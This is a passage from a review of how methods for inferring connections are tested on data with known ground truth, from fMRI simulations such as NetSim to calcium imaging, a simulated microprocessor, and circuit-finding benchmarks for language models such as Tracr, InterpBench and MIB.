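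The team generated the data by running DCM backwards. Instead of starting with recordings and estimating the connections, they started with the connections and calculated the recordings. Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series*, later used the same simulator and describe how it works:

1. Choose which regions influence which, and give each connection a strength between 0.3 and 0.7.
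2. Give every region its own random input, which switches on for about 2.5 seconds at a time.
3. Calculate the neural activity, with a lag of about 50 milliseconds between regions. Most real lags are shorter, so this choice favours methods that rely on timing.
4. Convert the activity into an fMRI signal with the Balloon model, letting the delay of the blood response vary between regions with a standard deviation of half a second.
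5. Add measurement noise and keep one value every 3 seconds, which gives 200 values for a ten-minute scan.

On good data, several methods were very sensitive to whether two regions were connected. They included partial correlation, a version of it that shrinks weak values to zero, and some Bayes net methods, which look for a wiring diagram that explains which regions are independent once we know the others. Direction was much harder to infer. FMRIB rates one measure of direction, Patel's τ, as reasonably successful, and says methods based on time lags did very poorly. Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour (2011) call the results for all 38 procedures disappointing, because none could reliably find connections and their directions without many false connections, many missed ones, or both.

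Partial correlation can succeed in a sparse network because the false connections created by conditioning on a collider are often weak there. Suppose A and B are independent and both drive C with a strength of 0.5, and every region has noise of variance 1. The partial correlation is 0.45 for each true connection and −0.20 between A and B, so a cut-off of 0.3 on its size gives the right map. If A and B drive four regions instead of one, the partial correlation falls to 0.35 for each true connection and becomes −0.50 between A and B. No cut-off on size can then keep the true connections and exclude the false one. Success in a sparse simulation is therefore weak evidence that partial correlation would work in a densely connected brain.

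### Why timing helped so little

NetSim's neural lags were about a tenth of the typical variation in delays in the blood response. If those delays are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two regions' delays has a standard deviation of 0.71 seconds, so the sending region's signal peaks after the receiving region's in about 47% of connected pairs. Granger causality can also use finer timing information than the order of the peaks, but taking one image every 3 seconds destroys much of it.

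Bielczyk, Llera and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of hemodynamic variability and signal mixing*, tested whether faster scanning would solve the problem. They simulated two regions with one strong connection, kept the sender's blood response fixed, and tried 60,000 different responses for the receiver. To infer direction, they correlated the sender's signal with the receiver's signal one image later, then subtracted the sender's correlation with the receiver's signal one image earlier. Differences in blood response limited how often this method gave the right answer, and shortening the interval between images from 0.7 to 0.1 seconds did not help.

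Their measure is cruder than Granger causality, which first accounts for what each signal's own past can predict. So the result doesn't contradict the theory that Granger causality can work despite a slow blood response when sampling is fast and noise is low. But it shows that fast scanning alone doesn't make every lag-based method work.

### How badly drawn regions create false connections

The most damaging complication in NetSim was drawing regions that did not match the true functional boundaries, so that each recorded signal mixed activity from several sources.

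Suppose A drives B, and D drives C, with no connection between the two pairs:

B = A + e₁ and C = D + e₂,

where A, D, e₁ and e₂ are independent and have variance 1. B and C are neighbours, and a researcher draws the boundary between them slightly wrong. The recorded signals are then 0.8B + 0.2C and 0.2B + 0.8C. The table shows the partial correlation of each pair given the other two regions.

| Pair | Correct boundary | Wrong boundary |
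|---|---|---|
| A and B, or D and C | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.47 |
| A and C, or D and B | 0 | −0.17 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 |

The map should have two connections but now has five. Someone interpreting the signs might also conclude that A inhibits C. As with the noisy copy of a common cause, neither a longer scan nor conditioning can remove the false connections. FMRIB therefore advises great caution about results that use regions from a standard anatomical atlas.

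Bielczyk and colleagues compared the effects of signal mixing and blood flow. They simulated a four-region network and two altered versions, one with a single connection reversed and one with a connection replaced by two weaker ones. They trained a classifier to distinguish the original from each altered version using only the six correlations between regions. They concluded that the slow blood response did not by itself hide the differences between networks, but mixed signals did.

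They represented mixing by adding slow random fluctuations to the neural activity, rather than blending two recorded regions' signals, as in the example. The blood response smooths away fast fluctuations but not slow ones, so the slow ones remain in the scan. NetSim's background noise was faster and weak, with a standard deviation of 5% of a region's input when that input was on. Real scans may therefore be harder to analyse than NetSim's, even when the regions are defined correctly.

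### Objections to the simulator

Jason Smith, who worked separately from the NetSim team, joined Chen and other colleagues in objecting to the use of one method's equations to judge all the others. Their 2013 paper, *Identifying effective connectivity parameters in simulated fMRI*, argues that a method will trivially fail if the data do not contain the kind of interaction it is meant to find. For example, a method that detects connections that change during a task would find nothing in data whose connections stay fixed.

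One simulation study generated data from an equation compatible with three methods: a version of dynamic causal modeling, a regression on the past activity of all the regions, and a model that switches between several linear systems. All three recovered connections better than chance, and the switching model was the most accurate. This suggests that regression on past activity can work when its assumptions hold, but the test was designed around those assumptions, so it can't show how often they hold in a brain.

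DCM has the opposite problem, because data from its own equations give it an unfair advantage. The review *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* expresses doubt that NetSim could compare it fairly with its rivals. In *Network discovery with DCM*, for instance, DCM selected the correct structure in all 200 simulated data sets, but the data came from the model that it was fitting. The paper compares this result favourably with NetSim's. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues note that this search method assumes that every connection runs in both directions, so the perfect score covers only which regions are connected, not which one drives the other.

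A newer version of DCM can be at a disadvantage on data simulated with the original version. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* explains that spectral DCM, which researchers use to study people at rest, assumes continual fluctuations within the brain, whereas the paper's simulated activity came only from outside inputs.

One response is to use several simulators. Wang, Bénar and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic framework for functional connectivity measures*, tested 42 methods on more than 10,000 data sets from five kinds of model. Two of the models imitated EEG and fMRI, and the other three were abstract systems with different combinations of linear and nonlinear behaviour. They aimed to help researchers choose a method for a particular type of data, not to find the best method overall.

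### Feedback and direction in later simulations

Only 2 of NetSim's 28 simulations included feedback loops, although anatomists have found that many connections between cortical regions run both ways. Feedback can hide a connection completely. Suppose that

X = ½Y + e₁ and Y = −½X + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent and have equal variance. Y excites X while X inhibits Y, but their correlation is exactly zero because the positive and negative influences cancel.

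Sanchez-Romero and colleagues built 18 small networks with feedback and also looked for the direction of influence without relying on timing. Suppose region X is active in 10% of images, and region Y is active whenever X or an independent input e is active, with e also active in 10% of images. Y is active every time X is, but X is active only 53% of the time that Y is. This asymmetry suggests that X drives Y. It disappears if the signals are Gaussian, and a hidden driver can also produce it. If Z drives both regions and X copies Z, the recordings are the same even though X has no effect on Y.

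Filtering can also remove the asymmetry. FMRIB (2012) found that a filter in two of the NetSim simulations had removed far more slow activity than intended. Correcting the filter did not change the main conclusions, but Patel's τ and another method that uses non-Gaussian signals became somewhat better at finding the direction of influence.

Sanchez-Romero and colleagues scored each method by its *precision*, the share of inferred arrows that were true, and its *recall*, the share of true arrows that it found. Across the 18 networks, several methods had average precision above 80%, and two new ones, FASK and Two-Step, also had recall above 80%. Granger causality had good recall but lower precision, because it often treated one-way connections as two-way. A method that drew both arrows on every connection would have perfect recall but reveal nothing about direction. No method was good at finding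 pairs like X and Y above, where one region excites the other and is inhibited by it.

They then tested the two new methods on larger networks based on fibre tracing in macaques:

| Network | Regions | Arrows | FASK: precision, recall | Two-Step: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinned at random | 28 | 52 | 75%, 79% | 52%, 76% |
| Long-range connections only | 67 | 161 | 95%, 31% | 97%, 85% |
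| Complete | 91 | 1,615 | 99%, 2% | 82%, 28% |

These results are much better than NetSim's for direction, but they depended on favourable conditions. The researchers pooled ten simulated scans for each analysis and tuned each method on other simulations of the same kind, which nobody can do for a brain with unknown wiring. Even so, both methods missed most of the arrows in the complete network. Weak connections may have contributed to this as well as density, because the researchers had to make the connections in the two larger networks very weak to keep the activity stable. Pooling forty scans instead of ten raised FASK's recall on the long-range network from 31% to 63%.

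### Reconstructing connections between single cells

Recording single cells avoids the problem of drawing regions but has its own timing problems. Calcium imaging, the fluorescence method that Randi and colleagues used in worms, can follow hundreds or thousands of neurons in a dish. But each frame takes tens of milliseconds, much longer than a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next. Light from one cell also scatters onto its neighbours.

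Stetter, Battaglia and colleagues (2012), in *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals*, simulated an hour of calcium imaging recordings from networks whose wiring they had specified. Like real neuronal cultures, the networks alternated between sparse, irregular firing and bursts in which most neurons fired together. Networks with very different wiring could produce similar bursts.

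The researchers divided the frames into seven ranges of average brightness and reconstructed the network from each range, using equal amounts of data. The reconstruction was best at intermediate activity, between bursts. Noise dominated the dimmest frames. During bursts, almost any neuron's activity predicted almost any other's, so the strongest inferred connections often did not exist.

They therefore excluded the bursts and adapted transfer entropy to include influences within a single frame. This worked better than correlation or Granger causality, especially when they simulated scattered light. Correlation consistently overestimated how strongly the neurons clustered and underestimated how far their connections reached. An inaccurate map of connections can therefore mislead even researchers interested only in a network's general properties.

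When Stetter and colleagues applied the method to real cultures, they inferred moderate clustering and some long connections. They had no wiring diagram to check this against, and they had blocked inhibition with a drug to simplify the problem. They also assumed the number of connections, keeping the top 5% of inferred links so that each neuron would have about 100.

Some connections leave no evidence in a recording. Chambers, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble stacking mitigates biases in inference of synaptic connectivity*, simulated six networks of 1,200 spiking neurons. They called a connection recruited if the receiving neuron fired at the same time as the sender, or just after it, at least once. The share of connections recruited rose from only 35–46% with 5-millisecond time bins to 61–72% with 80-millisecond bins, partly because longer bins include more coincidences.

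Chambers and colleagues scored methods only on recruited connections, since no method could infer the others from spikes. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it overstates how much of the wiring they find. If half of the connections are recruited and a method finds 60% of those, it has found only 30% of the wiring. Different methods found different connections, and a weighted combination of methods did better than any single one. The researchers had to learn the weights from networks with known wiring, but the weights still worked on the other simulated networks.

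### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

All these simulations use equations that researchers wrote to imitate neurons. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, instead used a real device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor from the Apple I. An Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed the chip's circuits and built an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran this simulation as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike.

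| Method | Result | Known facts about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering the wiring diagram | Several apparent types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Disabling each transistor in turn | 186 were necessary for only one game | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Relating activity to pixel brightness | A few transistors were strongly tuned to it | The five they show have no direct role in setting it |
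| Correlating transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination among 64 | The interactions are very simple |
| Averaging activity over an area | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality between areas | Some correct arrows, some wrong or missing | Engineers know which parts feed which |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some followed the clock and the read–write signal | Both signals are real, but say little about how the chip computes |

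The Granger analysis compared five areas with known functions. It correctly indicated that the decoder, which interprets instructions, affects the status bits, and that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results. But it also indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. In Pitfall, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording did not count the correct and incorrect inferred influences, so we can't compare the method's accuracy here with its accuracy in fMRI simulations.

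The lesion results could mislead in a different way. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while disabling any one of 1,565 others had no effect. These causal results are correct because the researchers directly disabled each transistor, but it would be a mistake to call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor". If only one game needed to add two numbers while starting up, disabling part of the adder would stop only that game, but the adder's function would still be addition. An ablation that affects only one of a language model's tasks leaves the same uncertainty about what the component computes.

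Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation, such as addition. They also admit that better theories would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

### Whether a processor is a fair substitute for a brain

Jonas and Kording accept the objection that brains differ from processors in many ways. Neurons are noisy and far more varied than transistors, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs. Brains also work slowly and in parallel, and they evolved rather than being designed. But Jonas and Kording argue that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic, and they could record and change any part of it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to reveal more about a brain.

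This reply is only partly convincing. A method can fail on a simpler system if it relies on a feature that only the more complex system has. For example, averaging activity over an area makes sense if neighbouring neurons do similar things. A shared clock also makes transistors switch together in a way that neurons may not. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that these methods can produce familiar and plausible results from a system they do not explain. Neuroscientists therefore cannot treat brain-like rhythms or strong tuning as signs that an analysis has worked.

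The objection is weaker for language models, which are deterministic and completely readable, like the chip. But their circuits were produced by training, not by an engineer, so researchers have no design document to check an analysis against, except in special cases such as transformers compiled from a known program.

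## Artificial networks built with known mechanisms

Researchers who want to score an interpretability method build networks whose mechanism they chose in advance, because they can have every weight of an ordinary language model without knowing its mechanism. The weights determine the result of any intervention, but Méloux and colleagues found many valid descriptions of one tiny XOR network whose weights they knew completely. Even when there is a single right answer, it can be hard to read from the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover short programs from transformers compiled from them. It recovered the exact program just over 30% of the time, although more than 70% of the programs it produced behaved the same as the original.

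### Compiling programs into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe *Tracr*, a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into transformer weights. RASP is a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Tracr compiles operations on each token separately into MLPs, and operations that combine information from several tokens into attention heads.

One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP writes 1 for each "x" and 0 for every other token, and an attention head then averages these values. The residual stream has 14 numbers: 12 for the input, one for the MLP's result and one for the answer.

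Compiled models are tidier than trained ones, with a separate part of the residual stream for each variable and mostly zero weights and activations. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection to compress the stream into fewer dimensions. For the "x" program, six dimensions worked about as well as 14. A compressed sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original had a separate slot for each position a token could move to, while the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. Compression made the model more realistic, but nobody could still be sure that it followed the program.

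Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar" that any method should meet. A method that passes them may still fail on a trained model.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train new networks to imitate compiled ones. They assign each part of a program to particular attention heads and MLPs. During training, they replace the activations for one part with those from another input and make the corresponding change in the compiled model. If the two outputs differ, they penalize the new network.

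This still allows components outside the intended circuit to affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the component assigned to x has the value h = x. The network outputs 2h + g + 2, where g is a component outside the circuit that copies h. Patching h always gives the right answer because g changes with it. Patching g alone also changes the output, so g is part of the real mechanism. Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch components outside the circuit and penalize any change in the output.

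Researchers made 86 networks this way, 85 from compiled programs and one from a simplified circuit for the Mary and John task. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. When researchers ablate the parts that a circuit search rejects, the networks also respond more like ordinary ones than compiled models do.

The training does not guarantee that the circuit is complete. If a component outside it adds 5 on every input, swapping its output between inputs has no effect, but setting it to zero removes the 5. Gupta and colleagues found that zeroing components outside the circuits affected the output, while setting them to their averages did not. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they consider zeroing an unreliable test.

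### How well search methods recover known circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of these networks:

- *ACDC* patches connections one at a time and deletes those that barely affect the output.
- *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies attribution patching to connections instead of components.
- *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) averages the gradients at several points between two inputs.
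- *Subnetwork probing* learns which parts it can remove without changing the behaviour. One version removes components and the other removes connections.

ACDC was clearly better than the version of subnetwork probing that removes components (p ≈ 0.0004), but not significantly different from EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 networks could easily miss a modest difference.

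They also argue that a method that fails on such small, simple networks will not give faithful results on the largest models. This is probably right for most failures, but plain EAP's poor performance may be an exception. They suspect the cause was the networks' unusually small gradients, which may be a side effect of training them to perfect scores. An ordinary model might not have this problem.

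Tan, Maynard and colleagues extended the collection in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) and found it less varied than its size suggests. Of the 84 networks they considered, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others, and one was defective. They also tried to add 30 programs but kept only 8, mainly because the trained networks failed to reproduce the programs' behaviour. The remaining networks may therefore over-represent mechanisms that are easy to train.

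Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on 16 networks and added *graph circuit learning*, which trains a separate network on known circuits to recognize which connections belong to a circuit. The table shows the median precision and recall when each method could select no more connections than the true circuit contains. The last column shows how much of the network's behaviour the selected circuits preserved, averaged over ten circuit sizes.

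| Method | Precision | Recall | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 71% | 56% | 96% |
| EAP-IG | 58% | 58% | 95% |
| EAP | 60% | 59% | 83% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 50% | 47% | 95% |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 50% | 36% | 86% |
| Graph circuit learning | 53% | 46% | 82% |

No method found more than 59% of the true connections in a typical network, even though these methods can use interventions, gradients or known circuits from other networks. Preserving a network's behaviour was also an unreliable sign that a method had found the right circuit. For example, graph circuit learning found more true connections than subnetwork probing on components, but its circuits preserved less behaviour.

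These results look better when measured by *AUROC*, the usual headline score. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Graph circuit learning had a median AUROC of 0.946. In a network with 262 candidate connections, of which 15 are true, an average of 13 false connections would rank above each true one at that score.

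### Scoring circuits in ordinary models

Ordinary models have no known circuit to compare with, so the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores methods by intervention. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, keep a fraction k of a model's connections and patch the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt. They then calculate

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

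where m measures the model's preference for the correct answer and "nothing" means that they patched every connection. If f is 1, the circuit prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. Their *circuit–model distance* (CMD) is the average size of 1 − f over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best.

They tested four language models on the Mary and John task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They also trained one network with a known circuit, following Gupta and colleagues, and scored it by AUROC. The table shows some of the results.

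| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | Mary and John, GPT-2, CMD | Mary and John, Llama 3.1, CMD | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | – | – |
| EAP, contrasting prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, applied to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
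| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

Patching each connection had the best CMD on GPT-2 but ranked connections worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow. The method also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss those that matter only in combination. With a single known circuit, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

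CMD may also favour methods that search with the same kind of patch it uses, which would put observational methods at a disadvantage. CMD is based on contrasting prompts. The version of EAP that patches in activations from such prompts had much lower CMDs than the version that uses averages, even though it did slightly worse on the known circuit.

The benchmark also tests whether methods can find the part of an activation vector that holds a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer. Distributed alignment search, the supervised method from the dispute over patching directions, did best. SAE features did no better than the raw numbers in the vector, which is another reason to be cautious about maps that use SAE features as their units.

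Later in 2025, three teams submitted eight new circuit-finding methods to a shared task based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries matched or beat the earlier methods in most comparisons. On a second measure, the average of f, a combination of four methods scored 2.43 for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. This means that, on average, its circuits preferred the correct answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits are useful for finding the parts that help with a task, but they describe the whole model poorly. The paper lists no known-circuit scores for the new entries.

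*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which looks for circuits in the geometry of answer tokens, still evaluates them by CMD and the average of f.

### The missing test of observational methods

None of these benchmarks scores correlation, Granger causality, Ising couplings or any other method that infers connections purely from activation statistics. The closest method they score is *information flow routes*, which Mueller and colleagues describe as non-causal. It draws a connection when one component's output vector closely resembles a later component's input vector. The resemblance shows that the first component supplied much of what reached the second, but not that the second used it.

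Its AUROC of 0.71 on the known circuit is respectable, but one network is little evidence. On ordinary models, its CMD was better than that of random scores in 8 of 11 comparisons, sometimes by very small margins, and worse in the other three.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) asks a different question, whether two networks use the same algorithm, and comes close to testing it observationally. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting. They used Gupta and colleagues' technique to train 100 networks for each program.

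They then compared the networks' internal activations. Their score is 0 if a network's activations are always more similar to those of its own program's variants than to those of the other program's networks, and 1 if they are no more similar. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Activations can therefore reveal broad differences between algorithms. But the score does not measure which component acts on which, and networks trained to imitate the same compiled model may resemble each other in ways unrelated to the algorithm.

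Song and colleagues did check inferred arrows against known ones, but their artificial data came from their own equation and not from a transformer. A proper test would run observational methods on transformers with known connections and vary the problems that neuroscientists have already simulated:

| Problem in brain recordings | What to vary in the transformer |
|---|---|
| Shared inputs | How many unconnected components read the same earlier component |
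| Unrecorded neurons | The share of components hidden from the method |
| Slow sampling | How many layers the method can see |
| Badly drawn regions | How far the recorded units mix the true ones, for example by rotating them |
| Dense wiring | How many inputs each component has |
| Short recordings | The number of prompts |

The artificial networks don't need to imitate differences in blood flow in the brain. They don't need feedback loops either, because a single pass through a transformer has none. The order of the layers gives the direction of any connection, so methods should be scored only on finding which connections exist.

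The test should also vary how much each component changes independently of the others. Suppose someone edits the compiled "x" program so that its MLP writes a second copy of its result that no later component reads. Only the original is connected to the attention head, but the two have identical activations on every prompt, so any method that uses only activations must give them the same score. If the copy is wrong on a random 10% of tokens, and half of all tokens are "x", its correlation with any later value is 0.8 times the original's. With enough data, a method could then tell them apart. Gradually increasing the error rate would show how much independent variation each method needs to distinguish the two.

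In Bayes net methods, as in the ideal version of oCSE, conditioning on a component's inputs can make its true connections disappear. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a 2026 series on a toy network, makes a similar point about standard causal graphs.

Such a test would need little new software. *CircuitKIT* (2026) already combines thirteen circuit-finding methods with matched baselines, so researchers could run observational methods alongside them on the same networks. The results might still not transfer to ordinary models, a concern Bayat Makou and colleagues note about synthetic benchmarks in general.

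### Two subcircuits with the same behaviour

The toy-network series shows, on a very small scale, what interventions can add. Two candidate subcircuits, numbered 34 and 44, reproduced the full network's outputs equally well, even on noisy and unfamiliar inputs. Comparing only outputs is a weaker kind of observation than analysing recorded activations.

After changes to neurons that the full network and the subcircuits shared, subcircuit 34's output followed the full network's slightly more closely than subcircuit 44's did. Extreme values were less informative because they pushed the neurons to their limits and made most subcircuits look alike.

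*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then treats each subcircuit as a single component and swaps activations between two inputs. The first two tests check whether restoring the subcircuit's original activations brings back the original answer, and whether replacing them removes it. Several subcircuits passed both perfectly. The other two tests make the same swaps in the rest of the network. If restoring the rest can bring back the answer, the subcircuit is missing something important. Subcircuit 34 had the highest score on both of these.

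The interventions therefore identified a set of neurons but not the connections between them. Several versions of subcircuit 34 had the same neurons but different connections, and all scored the same. The tests used only the network's four standard inputs, so a wider range might have distinguished these versions. But testing the group again did not determine its connections, as with Deng and colleagues' steering experiments.

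### Random networks and the dead salmon

Researchers can test a method on a network whose circuit is known and check whether the method finds that circuit. They can also run the method on a network that has learned nothing and see whether it still returns an explanation.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose signal was associated with the task. It had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some were likely to show an association by chance.

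The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. On 300 film reviews, several components of the random model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected). A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

Only the first result is directly comparable to the salmon finding, because correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe's accuracy was real, since a random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and a classifier can learn that "terrible" usually appears in negative reviews. That accuracy doesn't show that the network had learned to recognize sentiment.

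The suggested remedy is to run the same analysis on randomized versions of the network and check whether the trained network scores higher. If it scores higher than all B randomized versions, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. For probes, this comparison removed some false findings and substantially reduced other effects. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, randomize only one block of layers, or use a partly trained model.

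Other methods have also produced plausible explanations of random networks. The paper cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable SAE features in random transformers, and Sutter and colleagues, who found that even methods based on interventions can match random networks to high-level algorithms. It argues that the underlying problem is identifiability, which better statistics can't fix. Researchers have to restrict the explanations they allow or use interventions for which the rival explanations predict different results.

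The dead salmon is an imperfect analogy for claims about influence. A dead brain has no neural activity, but the components of a transformer with random weights do affect one another. Ablating one changes later activations, so a causal arrow between two components may be correct even though the network has learned nothing.

A random network is still a useful control for co-activation maps. If Deng and colleagues ran their procedure on one and still found a China component, this would show that the text and architecture can produce it without training. To find out whether a particular arrow is false, researchers need a network that they know lacks that connection.
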